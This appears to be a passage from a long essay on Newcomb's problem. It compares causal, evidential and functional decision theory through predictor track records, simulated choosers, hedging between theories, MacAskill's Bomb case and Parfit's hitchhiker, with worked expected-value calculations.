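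This suspicion probably doesn't explain every case of one-boxing. If the visible sum were $100,000, *c* would have to be above 10%, which is a lot of doubt for someone who understands the rules. Some one-boxers also deny having it. One of them, commenting on the LessWrong post *Why Bayesians should two-box in a one-shot*, expects to remain a one-boxer even with a complete understanding of physics.

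How much a record should raise *c* depends on what else could explain it. Suppose you think there is one chance in a million that the predictor is 99% accurate by ordinary means, one in a billion that players' choices somehow determine the contents, which would make every forecast correct, and that otherwise the predictor is guessing. After ten straight correct forecasts, *c* is still only about one in a million. It passes 0.1% after 23 and keeps rising, to 0.27% after 100, because a perfect run is more likely if choices determine the contents than if the predictor is 99% accurate. But if a predictor with ordinary skill would also be right every time, a perfect run would be equally likely under both explanations, and *c* would never quite reach 0.1%.

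### Everyday evidence about causation

The LessWrong post argues that no record could raise *c* enough. According to the post, one-boxers think Omega's record is so good that their understanding of physics is more likely to be wrong than Omega's next forecast. But anyone who trusts observation this much should also count every occasion on which a later event failed to affect an earlier one. These occasions vastly outnumber the correct predictions you could ever see. The prizes would therefore have to differ by many more orders of magnitude before one-boxing made sense, and the post calls it doubtful that a human being could value any prize so highly.

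The post inverts Bayes' rule by dividing the probability of a correct forecast by the prior probability that Omega is always right. Suppose you start out 50% confident that Omega is always right and 50% confident that it is tossing a coin. One correct forecast should raise your confidence that it is always right to 2/3, but the post's formula gives 1.5, which is impossible for a probability. The error is easy to correct and has little effect on the argument, which depends mainly on how much evidence there is on each side.

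The more serious problem is that the two bodies of evidence don't conflict. One commenter asks what part of physics prevents someone from scanning your brain and predicting what you will do. Another, who does not defend one-boxing, says that predicting a choice violates no causal law, but that believing your choice affects the boxes would contradict one.

The post assumes that if Omega cannot violate causality, the opaque box is just as likely to be empty whether you take one box or two. This confuses causal independence, where neither thing influences the other, with probabilistic independence, where neither is evidence about the other. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes the two. If your choice and Omega's prediction have a common cause, you can accept both Omega's record and everything you have observed about causation, and CDT then recommends taking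 both boxes.

The post seems right that a run of correct forecasts is weak evidence for backward causation. But choices could also affect the contents of the boxes by ordinary means, and everyday experience doesn't count against that. Another commenter asks how likely it is that Omega has rigged the boxes to change their contents the instant you indicate your choice. Neal mentions McKay (2004), who wondered whether a player might have reason to believe in influence on the past, but decided this raised too many new problems and considered the possibility of cheating instead.

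Suppose that after a long run you think it 95% likely that the past players were accomplices, 4% likely that the predictor is a good judge of character, and 1% likely that a trapdoor empties the box when someone reaches for both. Under CDT, one-boxing is then worth $9,000 more than two-boxing. The chance of a trapdoor is ten times the 0.1% threshold, and under the other two explanations one-boxing only loses you $1,000. The same loss would apply if the predictor used hypnosis, since your choice would depend on the contents of the box and have no effect on them.

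### Seeing the future

*The Absurdity of Rational Choice* (Bourne and Caddick Bourne 2024) also describes how the predictor might work by foresight, either perceiving your future choice or receiving a message from someone who has watched you make it. Your choice would then cause the box to be full or empty, so a causal decision theorist could take one box to get the million. An evidential decision theorist would take one box without needing to know how the predictor works.

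The decision theorist James Joyce excludes such cases by definition, since he requires the chooser in a Newcomb problem to believe that the choice doesn't affect the prediction. Huw Price considers this a matter of terminology. Either way, a real player would have to decide how likely it was that the predictor had foresight. Bourne and Caddick Bourne leave open what evidence should persuade someone that causation can run backwards.

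Bourne and Caddick Bourne also consider a predictor that receives an accurate record from the future of how many boxes you take. If you decide on both boxes, you can get the million only if some accident makes you take just one. They think a causal theorist could still reasonably try for both, to avoid deliberately throwing away $1,000. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. If you are certain that your choice determines the contents, *c* is 1, and trying for both boxes gives up almost a million dollars to gain a thousand.

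Price's more radical argument involves no predictor. God offers you an opaque box and a transparent box containing a thousand. The opaque box will contain a million if a fair coin lands tails at midnight and nothing if it lands heads. Satan, who can see the future, tells you that the coin lands tails for 99% of the people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99% of those who take both. Price thinks you should obviously use the tip and take one box. David Lewis was a two-boxer, but he accepted that news from the future can override what you know about chances, so Price argues that Lewis would have had trouble refusing to use the tip.

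Price proposes changing what "causal" means. Under his definition, your choice influences an outcome if an expert would treat the choice as evidence about that outcome when deciding what to do. A predictor's record could then itself show that your choice influences the contents of the opaque box, and causal reasoners would take one box.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne reply that a causal theorist can ignore Satan and accept looking foolish, as two-boxers already do in the original problem. That position seems consistent, though uncomfortable. Price's definition removes the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory (EDT), but someone who thinks that influencing something means making it happen has little reason to adopt it.

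### A predictor who simulates you

Neal argues that a causal reasoner would have grounds to take one box if the predictor were extremely accurate, even without backward causation. He thinks that to be right about 99.99% of people, a predictor would have to simulate their thoughts and surroundings in detail, because your choice might depend on whether a particular memory surfaces while you deliberate or your pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation.

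He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works rather than what it is made of. A good enough simulation of you would then be conscious. It would have your memories and seem to itself to be standing in front of two boxes, so while you are deliberating, you can't tell whether you are the original or the simulation.

If you are the simulated chooser, the predictor has not yet filled the real box, and your choice determines what goes into it. The online commentary *Notes on can you control the past* makes the general point that you can exist at several points in time and control what comes after each, but nothing before the earliest. Neal's table gives the real chooser's winnings in each case.

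| | You are real, and the simulation took one box | You are real, and the simulation took both | You are simulated, and the real chooser will take one box | You are simulated, and the real chooser will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

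Neither choice is better in every column, so dominance no longer settles the matter. If you are equally likely to be either chooser, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

1/2 × (−$1,000) + 1/2 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The causal figure doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy *R*, because one-boxing has the same effect whatever the other chooser does. EDT also favours one-boxing, by $999,000 × *R*, which is about twice as much when *R* is close to 1. Neal explains that the causal figure counts the effect of only one of the two choosers. If both take one box, the real chooser ends up $999,000 richer than if both take two.

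### How much the assumptions matter

The simulated chooser will never spend the money, and the predictor will presumably switch the simulation off after the choice. If, as the simulation, you would not care about the real chooser's winnings, you should decide as if you were real, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the simulated chooser has nearly the same thoughts as the real one and is never sure of being a different person. Who you are also changes from minute to minute, so he thinks caring only about "me" in this narrow sense would imply not caring about your own future.

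Someone could reasonably answer that your future self will remember being you, whereas the real chooser will remember nothing of what the simulation went through. But the argument doesn't require you to care about the real chooser as much as about yourself. Let *s* be your probability of being the simulated chooser, and *a* how much you would then value a dollar for the real chooser, as a fraction of how much you value your own. One-boxing is better if

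*s* × *a* × *M* > (1 − *s*) × *K*

If the chance *s* that you are the predictor's simulation is 1/2, you have grounds to take one box as long as you care about the real chooser's winnings more than 0.1% as much as your own (the weight *a*). If you care about them as much as your own, *s* only has to be above 1 in 1,001.

Doubts about consciousness lower *s* in the same way. If you are sure that no simulation could be conscious, you know that you are real, and you should treat the predictor like one who relies on statistics. If you think there is a 10% chance that a simulation could be conscious, and this gives you a 5% chance of being simulated, one-boxing is still far better. Neal assumes you know that the predictor uses simulation, but by this calculation a modest suspicion would be enough to favor one-boxing. It is less clear how to get from a suspicion that a simulation exists to a probability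 that you are the simulation.

The weaker step is the inference from the predictor's accuracy to the claim that it simulates the players. By the rule of succession, 100 correct forecasts in a row support an accuracy of about 99%, and it would take nearly 10,000 in a row to support 99.99%. Even that record could come from interviewing the players, if they all had firm opinions about Newcomb's problem. The record suggests simulation only if it includes many people who changed their minds after the predictor had examined them.

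It is also unclear whether anyone could simulate a person so closely. Neal says this would be possible in principle under classical physics, but that under quantum physics no one can copy a system's complete state without disturbing it. Thought might depend only on coarser features of the brain, which a predictor could measure. He guesses that a conscious simulation quite similar to you is possible in principle, but that for some people the simulation would often choose differently than they would.

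Artificial intelligences running on ordinary digital computers would be much easier to predict than humans. Someone could copy such a program exactly, run the copy on a faster computer in the same artificial environment, and see what it chose. But Neal doesn't conclude that the program should choose as a human should, because his argument relies on there being two choosers who can't tell which they are. Two identical programs running in identical environments may be only one conscious being.

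He rejects the idea that the real and simulated choosers are a single person who must make the same choice. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and forecasts whatever the majority does, and that the real chooser and the three simulated ones can all randomise. A simulated chooser's decision then affects the forecast only if the other two simulations disagree. The best plan is for each chooser to take both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000. This rarely changes the majority and occasionally lets the real chooser collect the extra $1,000. The plan is worth only eight cents more on average than always taking one box, but it works because the choosers can make different choices.

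Neal's argument may also explain why one-boxing seems so much more attractive when the predictor is almost never wrong. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* attributes the special appeal of infallibility to a cognitive illusion. But learning that the predictor is 99.99% accurate rather than 90% could reasonably change your mind about how it works, and so about whether you might be a simulation. That reasoning would not justify treating 100% accuracy very differently from 99.99%.

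### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Even if you are sure that you are real and that your choice can't affect the contents, you might not be sure that CDT is correct. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that decision theory should account for this uncertainty. One way is to multiply the value each theory gives an act by your credence in that theory, then add the results.

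Let *x* be your credence in EDT, and suppose that the rest goes to CDT. EDT favours one-boxing by (2*R* − 1) × *M* − *K*, while CDT favours two-boxing by *K*. If a dollar counts equally under both theories, one-boxing comes out ahead when

*x* > *K* / ((2*R* − 1) × *M*)

| Predictor's accuracy | Advantage of one-boxing under EDT | Advantage of two-boxing under CDT | Credence in EDT needed to take one box |
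|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $19,000 | $1,000 | 1/20 |
| 60% | $199,000 | $1,000 | 1/200 |
| 90% | $799,000 | $1,000 | 1/800 |
| 100% | $999,000 | $1,000 | 1/1,000 |

A better track record therefore lets someone with less confidence in EDT take one box, but it makes the most difference when accuracy is low. Raising accuracy from 51% to 60% cuts the credence needed by a factor of ten, while going from 90% to 100% barely changes it.

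Very few people could claim to be more than 99.8% sure of causal decision theory. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021) that nobody should be nearly certain of it while intelligent, well-informed decision theorists disagree.

One argument for hedging between CDT and EDT uses a case in which the visible box is empty and the opaque box contains $1 million if a 99% accurate predictor expected you to take it alone. Under CDT, it makes no difference whether you also take the empty box, but under EDT, leaving it is worth $980,000. It seems clear that you should leave the empty box even if you are 90% confident in CDT, because you have nothing to lose.

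In their next case, the visible box contains a million doses of a cure for a fatal disease. The opaque box contains another million doses and a stick of gum if the predictor expected you to take only that box; otherwise it is empty. They think you should take both boxes, because a million lives are at stake if CDT is right and only a stick of gum if EDT is right. The argument requires a practically infallible predictor, since under EDT even a tiny chance of an extra million doses would outweigh the gum. No finite track record could establish that the predictor is that accurate.

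In another example, you can pay $5 for a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory. Neither theory recommends buying it, because an evidentialist would do better to keep the $5 and take one box, and a causal theorist to keep it and take both. Yet if lives depended on your choice, it would seem reckless not to spend the $5. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that there must be a sense of "ought" that takes your uncertainty about the theories into account.

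Hedging need not favour EDT overall. MacAskill uses it to make sense of why people side with CDT in the smoking lesion case but against it in the Psychopath Button, where you could kill every psychopath by pressing a button that you think only a psychopath would press. He argues that hedging also gives strong new reasons to prefer CDT.

MacAskill and colleagues reach a different conclusion for altruists. In their main example, the visible box contains one dose of a cure and the opaque box contains ten doses or none. If the predictor is 90% accurate, EDT favours one-boxing by seven lives and CDT favours two-boxing by one, so one-boxing requires a credence in EDT above 1/8. But the universe is probably very large and may contain many people like you facing similar decisions. If you are one of 100 people who always choose alike, your choice is evidence about all 100 outcomes. EDT then favours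 one-boxing by 700 lives, while CDT still favours two-boxing by one, so a credence above 1/701 is enough. The threshold doesn't change for a player who cares only about their own winnings, and at 90% accuracy it is still 1/800.

### Whether the theories' stakes are comparable

These calculations require a common scale for the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, so both should assign the same value to each outcome.

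"The Evidentialist's Wager" considers the objection that its common scale for comparing EDT and CDT unfairly favours EDT, and compares the problem with uncertainty between two moral theories. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the average. If you scale the two theories to agree about a one-person world, then giving a unit of wellbeing to each of a million people counts a million times as much under the total theory. Anyone who hedged between them would nearly always follow the total theory, which seems to be an artefact of the scale.

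MacAskill and colleagues reply that a shared scale sometimes makes the stakes higher for CDT. Suppose you are playing for charity, with $10,000 in the visible box and $20,000 or nothing in the opaque one, and the predictor is 99% accurate. Your evil twin always chooses as you do but plays for half as much, and the twin's winnings go to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. The causal advantage of two-boxing is still $10,000, but the evidential advantage of one-boxing falls from $9,600 to $4,800.

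This shows that the scale doesn't always favour EDT, although evil twins are presumably rarer than ordinary people who resemble you. A causal theorist might also object to counting the $799,000 as a stake, since they think one-boxing does nothing to bring it about. But someone who gives EDT some credence can't consistently dismiss its figure just because CDT does.

The harder problem is that you could be uncertain about hedging too. Some philosophers think you should follow whichever theory you find most probable, which for most decision theorists would mean taking both boxes. To weigh that rule against hedging, you would need a further rule, which you could also be uncertain about, and so on without end. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and leave open whether people ought to hedge. They claim only that altruists who ought to hedge should generally act as EDT recommends.

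## Functional decision theory: why it matters how the predictor succeeds

Provided your choice can't affect what is in the boxes, evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT) each recommend the same choice for any two predictors who are equally accurate about you. Functional decision theory (FDT) may recommend different choices depending on how the predictors succeed. For example, it may recommend taking one box if the predictor works out how you reason, but both if the predictor looks up where you were born.

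### The procedure step by step

In CDT, you vary your act and hold the earlier forecast fixed, whereas in FDT you vary the output of your decision procedure (the rules that turn your beliefs and goals into a choice). Yudkowsky and Soares apply FDT to a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

1. Treat the output of your decision procedure as a variable that can be "one box" or "both boxes".
2. Find everything that depends on this output. Your act does, and so does the forecast if the predictor made it by modelling how you decide.
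3. Set the output to "one box", update whatever depends on it, and leave everything else alone. The opaque box is now 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is $990,000.
4. Do the same for "both boxes". The opaque box is now 1% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is $11,000.
5. Choose the output with the higher payoff, which is "one box".

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, writes do(*X* = *x*) for setting the variable *X* to the value *x* from outside. In his notation, CDT maximises E(*U* | do(act = *a*)), and FDT maximises E(*U* | do(output = *a*)).

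One objection is that once you are nearly sure you will take one box, you should also be nearly sure that the opaque box is full, and could then take both. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that if you imagine yourself taking both boxes, you have to imagine your decision procedure giving a different output, and the predictor's model of it would have given that output too. This doesn't require a signal to travel back in time. They think it is a mistake to imagine changing your answer while a good model of your reasoning keeps the old one.

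### What depends on your reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares explain subjunctive dependence with calculators. If a calculator in Paris shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, you can be fairly sure that a working calculator in Tokyo will show the same result for the same sum, though neither affects the other. Both results depend on the same function, addition. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

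A predictor's mental model or simulation of you is like the second calculator. Errors in the model weaken the dependence but do not remove it. The smoking lesion doesn't compute anything, so a functional decision theorist ignores its correlation with smoking. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, states that, in general, FDT gives the same advice as CDT if your act is the only thing that depends on your decision function.

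Even an infallible predictor can create correlations that FDT ignores. In a case called XOR blackmail, you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether the rumour is true, and writes to you only if either you have no termites and will pay her $1,000 on reading the letter, or you have termites and won't pay. An evidential decision theorist who gets the letter pays, because paying is then a sure sign that the house has no termites. But your decision procedure affects only whether you get the letter, not whether you have termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, someone disposed to pay loses $100,900 on average, and someone disposed to refuse loses $100,000. Functional and causal decision theorists both refuse. The tickle defence can't help the evidentialist here, because even with perfect self-knowledge they would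 still pay.

### What a record can contribute

For a functional decision theorist, then, a run of correct forecasts matters mainly as evidence that the predictor models your reasoning. Let *m* be your probability that she does, and *R* her accuracy if so. If she doesn't, suppose that her forecast has nothing to do with your procedure. With *K* for the visible sum and *M* for the large one, FDT favours one-boxing when

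*m* × (2*R* − 1) × *M* > *K*

If *R* is 99%, *m* only has to be above about 0.1%.

Suppose you initially think it a million times more likely that a predictor uses crude statistics and is right 80% of the time than that she models people and is right 99% of the time. An evidential decision theorist would take one box immediately, because 80% accuracy is enough, whatever the method. Under FDT, you would take both boxes until you had seen 33 correct forecasts in a row, which would raise *m*, the probability that she models people, just past the threshold for taking one box.

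A longer run of correct predictions is better evidence that the predictor models how people reason only because crude statistics would probably have failed by then. If a gene test could predict people's choices 99% of the time, it would explain her record just as well as modelling would, and you couldn't tell from further successes which method she used. You would have to investigate her method directly, perhaps by testing whether she can still distinguish between people who have the same gene but reason differently.

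### When a small fact about method changes the advice

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like running their algorithm. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor knows only your nationality. Perhaps she has seen your past choices, or has painted the transparent box green because she knows you can't resist your favourite colour. On the most natural reading, FDT treats these as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. But the appeal of one-boxing, which was supposed to motivate FDT, never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the forecast.

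Defenders of FDT can accept this result, as Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, suggested to MacAskill. If the contents of the box depend only on your nationality, taking one box gives up $1,000 for nothing. FDT would still recommend one-boxing to most players who didn't know the predictor's method, since even a very slight suspicion that the predictor is modelling them is enough. But the result will disappoint anyone drawn to one-boxing because one-boxers end up rich, since Scots who take one box end up rich too.

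*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT on the grounds that a reliable predictor must have an accurate model of the player. To predict what a calculator will show for 34 + 42, you seem to need to know that it adds. Assuming an accurate model is reasonable for a predictor who is almost never wrong about anyone, but much too strong for one who is right 80% of the time.

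MacAskill also argues that FDT makes a sharp distinction where there is none. In his example, a physical process inclines people to one-box and also puts money in their boxes. FDT treats this case like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. If the process gradually becomes more complicated, until it amounts to a predictor thinking about what you will do, then at some point a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation to one-boxing. He finds this very implausible.

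The switch in FDT's advice need not be a serious problem. EDT's advice also switches when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. This causes no problem because the two options have equal expected value at that point. If subjunctive dependence came in degrees, FDT could switch just as smoothly, but nobody has explained how to measure those degrees.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, gives a version of the objection that allowing smooth degrees would not answer. The opaque box holds $3,000 or nothing, and the other holds $1,000. One predictor tests for a gene that matches people's choices 99.9% of the time. Another simulates each player and is wrong about exactly the same people as the gene test. FDT recommends taking both boxes with the first predictor and only the opaque box with the second. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it obvious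 that if two methods always give the same forecasts, your choice shouldn't depend on which one the predictor used.

He then supposes that both predictors send a signal and the first to arrive decides what goes in the box. If each is equally likely to win, FDT favours one-boxing by about $497. If you then learn that the gene test's signal arrived first, FDT recommends taking both boxes, even though the simulation would have put the same amount in your box. EDT and CDT both pass this test, because EDT recommends one box whichever signal arrives first and CDT recommends two. A functional decision theorist has to say that the methods agree about everyone who actually plays, but would have disagreed about you if your reasoning had led you to the other choice. That position is coherent, but it relies heavily on what would have happened in that case.

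### Supposing that a calculation had come out differently

The phrase "if your reasoning had come out differently" is also unclear. A fixed procedure given fixed inputs can have only one output, so imagining another is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018) points out that mathematicians sometimes suppose falsehoods, but only to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that your procedure had output "both" would imply that the opaque box was empty and also that it contained a million dollars.

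Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, and that ordinary people notice when someone is predicting them and allow for it. But they admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists. Pearl showed how to work out causes from observation and experiment, but there is no comparable method for subjunctive dependence, and they call finding one perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Until then, you have to work out for yourself what depends on your decision procedure, and you can't determine that from a predictor's record.

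Schwarz wonders why FDT doesn't instead use the supposition that you are the kind of person who takes one box, which is perfectly possible. But treating this as something you might learn about yourself brings back the correlations that FDT was meant to exclude. Bentham's Bulldog points out, about a similar proposal, that learning that your algorithm leads you to smoke would be evidence that you have the lesion.

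MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator computes something different from ours, but if it means "positive", it computes the same thing in different notation. Similarly, whether a predictor ran your algorithm might depend on how you chose to interpret her simulation. This problem seems less serious when the predictor uses the simulation's output to decide whether to fill a box, because that use gives the output a natural interpretation. It is more serious for predictors who only roughly imitate your reasoning.

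### Which rule wins more money

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that people who follow it end up with more. They restrict this to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what you would do, not on which theory leads you to do it, though they have no formal definition of fairness. One comment on the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's post defends the restriction by noting that for any theory, you can invent a world that punishes its followers.

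Schwarz answers that which theory does better depends on what you compare. If two people receive the same blackmail letter, the one who follows CDT and pays a small sum does far better than the one who follows FDT and accepts ruin. People who follow FDT may still do better over a lifetime, because fewer people would try to blackmail them. MacAskill adds that the lifetime comparison is between rules to live by, whereas CDT and EDT are meant to judge individual acts.

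Sjölander's question about which rule a government should teach allows a more precise comparison. If everyone learned a rule before the predictor examined them, their average winnings would be

*K* × P(they take both boxes) + *M* × (1 − P(the predictor expects both))

Let Δ be the increase in the chance of a two-boxing forecast when people learn a two-boxing rule instead of a one-boxing rule. The two-boxing rule gains each person *K* from the visible box and loses *M* × Δ from the opaque one, so it wins more money if

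Δ < *K*/*M*

which is 0.001 for the standard sums. If the predictor relied almost entirely on people's upbringing, and learning the rule changed only one forecast in 500, Δ would be 0.002. The one-boxing rule would still win, by $1,000 a person.

EDT's threshold for one-boxing is also *K*/*M*, but it applies to how much more often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for people who one-box than for people who two-box. You can estimate this difference from a track record. If the predictor is 90% accurate with each group, the difference is 0.8, but Δ could still be zero.

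The result covers every rule that always leads to the same choice, on the assumption that rules leading to the same choice also lead to the same forecasts. FDT would therefore win exactly as much as EDT wherever it recommends one-boxing. A rule that mixes the two choices could do slightly better than either. If people two-box with probability *p*, and the chance of a two-boxing forecast is *p*², the best value of *p* is 0.0005, which is worth 25 cents more than always one-boxing. A predictor who simply forecast each person's likelier choice would be easier to exploit. People who two-boxed just under half the time would always find the million and would collect almost $500 extra on average. (Nozick's rule of leaving the box empty for anyone who randomises would prevent this.)

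Sjölander's inequality doesn't depend on whether the predictor runs your algorithm. Δ could be large for a predictor who reads body language, although on MacAskill's reading of FDT this might count as mere correlation. But Δ is useful only for choosing a rule before the predictor forecasts your choice. A causal decision theorist could agree that schools should teach one-boxing and still take both boxes once they were filled.

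### When you can see what the predictor did

FDT's advice is hardest to accept when both boxes are transparent. Suppose the predictor puts in the million only if she expects you to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. Causal and evidential decision theorists who see the million take both boxes. A functional decision theorist leaves the $1,000, because with a 99% accurate predictor, people disposed to leave it win about $990,000 on average, while people disposed to take it win about $11,000.

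In this case the functional decision theorist at least gets the million, but in MacAskill's example, Bomb, she burns to death. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion (10⁻²⁴) simulated you, and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She left a note saying that she expected you to take Right. You are the only person left in the universe, and nobody will ever predict you again.

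Causal and evidential decision theorists pay the $100. FDT recommends taking Left. The table shows what happens to people with each disposition.

| What you would do on seeing the bomb | If the predictor is right | If she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Right | There is a bomb, and you pay $100 | Left is empty, and you take it for nothing |
| Take Left | Left is empty, and you take it for nothing | There is a bomb, and you burn to death |

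If avoiding this death is worth *D* dollars to you, being disposed to take Left costs you *D* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, while being disposed to take Right costs almost exactly $100. If you would pay a trillion dollars to avoid burning, for example, the risk from being disposed to take Left costs you a trillionth of a dollar. Left is the better disposition unless *D* is above 10²⁶.

MacAskill thinks any plausible theory should satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that when you know exactly what each act will bring you, you should choose the one that brings the most. You can see the bomb, so if you took Left you would knowingly give up your life to save $100. Your choice would also be the one case the predictor got wrong.

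Some replies concern details of the story. A commenter on the critique asks what the simulated player saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would presumably have taken it, so a bomb means that the predictor has already made a mistake, and FDT too recommends Right. The note is another problem, because a contrary player could always do the opposite of the prediction in it, and a predictor who left truthful notes could not then be so accurate. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) avoids both difficulties by removing the simulation and the note. In its version, the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb in a transparent box. The Right box contains a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up, and FDT still recommends Left.

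*Critiques of FDT* argues that you wouldn't know you would burn if you took Left, because you can't tell whether you are the real player or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real player $100. But even a 1% chance of being real would mean a 1% chance of burning to death if you took Left, so you would have to be almost certain that you were the simulation. You could be that certain only if you were already sure that you would take Left. As one commenter points out, a predictor could study your brain without simulating you, and FDT would presumably give the same advice.

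Demski offers a better reply in the comments on the critique. He argues that a decision problem should specify how people come to be in it, and that we should judge a policy by its expected results across everything that could have happened, using the probabilities from before you saw the bomb. MacAskill had objected that judging policies this way would mean ignoring what you learn. If you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski answers that a policy can respond to information, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" was the best policy all along. In Bomb, unlike the sandwich case, the predictor's action depended on how you would respond to what you saw.

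Once you can see what is in the box, the predictor's record no longer helps you judge its contents. The record still determines how often people with your disposition end up in front of a bomb, and under FDT that frequency still matters after you have become one of the few who do. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the same consequence in a case where a blackmailer's program will do $1,000,000 of damage unless you pay $1,000. If she starts the program by mistake for 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average. Under FDT, you should therefore refuse even when you are the victim of that mistake, but you should pay if her error rate is above 0.1%.

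No real track record could justify taking Left in Bomb. By the rule of succession, it would take about 10²⁴ correct forecasts in a row to support an error rate as low as the one in the story. Someone who doubts the story also has to consider the probability *b* that the predictor puts a bomb in Left whatever you would do. Being disposed to take Left is then worthwhile only if *b* × *D* is below $100, so if *D* is a trillion dollars, *b* has to be less than one in 10 billion. A functional decision theorist with ordinary doubts would therefore pay the $100 like everyone else. MacAskill's objection still holds, because his story rules out such doubts. But it shows FDT giving terrible advice only to someone who is more certain of a predictor than any track record could make them.

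Schwarz gives an example that doesn't need such an accurate predictor. A man is certain that having children would make him miserable, but thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that.

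The *Reframing* post suggests that people would find such advice less absurd if they thought of FDT as a theory of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that if you could bind yourself to a policy before the predictor examined you, you should choose the one that would work out best. On this view, a functional decision theorist takes Left to honor a commitment that was wise when she made it, even though doing so will now kill her. MacAskill prefers to apply CDT separately to acts and to dispositions. This lets him say that it was best to be the sort of person who would take Left, but that taking Left is still a mistake.

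## Promises between a chooser and a predictor

If functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of commitment, it should look most sensible when the time comes to keep a promise. The standard example is Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, you are dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take you to the city only if you agree to withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether someone is lying. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000.

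### Paying the driver after the rescue

Suppose you have reached the city, you will never see the driver again, and you care only about your own life and money. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should keep the $1,000, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. You should also keep it under evidential decision theory (EDT). In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is good news about a box you can't see into, but here you already know you are safe, so paying would give you no good news and lose you $1,000. Anyone who follows either theory and can foresee this can't honestly promise to pay. If they promise anyway, the driver will almost certainly notice the lie and leave them behind.

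A functional decision theorist pays the driver, because the driver decided whether to help by judging what you would do in the city. If your decision procedure output "don't pay", you would probably still be in the desert.

The driver doesn't have to be a good judge for this to be the better disposition. Let *R* be the probability that she judges you correctly, *M* the value of your life and *K* the fee, and count being left in the desert as zero. On average,

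V(payer) = *R* × (*M* − *K*)

V(non-payer) = (1 − *R*) × *M*

and the first is larger whenever

*R* > *M*/(2*M* − *K*)

For a life worth $1,000,000 and a fee of $1,000, the break-even accuracy is 50.025%. At 99% accuracy, payers average $989,010 and non-payers $10,000. If the fee were $500,000, the driver would have to be right two-thirds of the time to make paying worthwhile, and at $900,000, about 91% of the time.

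The threshold is slightly lower than the 0.5005 in Newcomb's problem because a payer gives up the $1,000 only after a rescue. It is exactly the same as in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, provided that you take both boxes whenever the million is missing. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two cases as equivalent and ask why many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Perhaps people focus on the visible money in one case and on death in the desert in the other, or perhaps they feel that refusing to pay would betray someone who had saved their life. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. But if gratitude explains why people would pay, the hitchhiker case is weaker evidence for FDT than it first appears, because someone who values keeping their word at more than $1,000 would pay under any of the three theories.

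The driver's track record would be hard to interpret. Suppose all 100 of her past passengers have paid. She might be an excellent judge of character, or she might pick up everyone and have met only honest people. In the second case, she would rescue a non-payer too. You also can't tell from her record how many of the people she left behind would have paid. To know whether being a payer would help you, you need to know how often she rescues payers and how often she rescues non-payers, which you can't learn from her passengers alone.

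### Binding yourself in advance

In the desert, causal and evidential decision theorists would both sign an enforceable contract to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though you had. A causal decision theorist can reply that signing the contract causes the rescue and paying without one doesn't, so it is consistent to sign a contract but refuse to pay without one.

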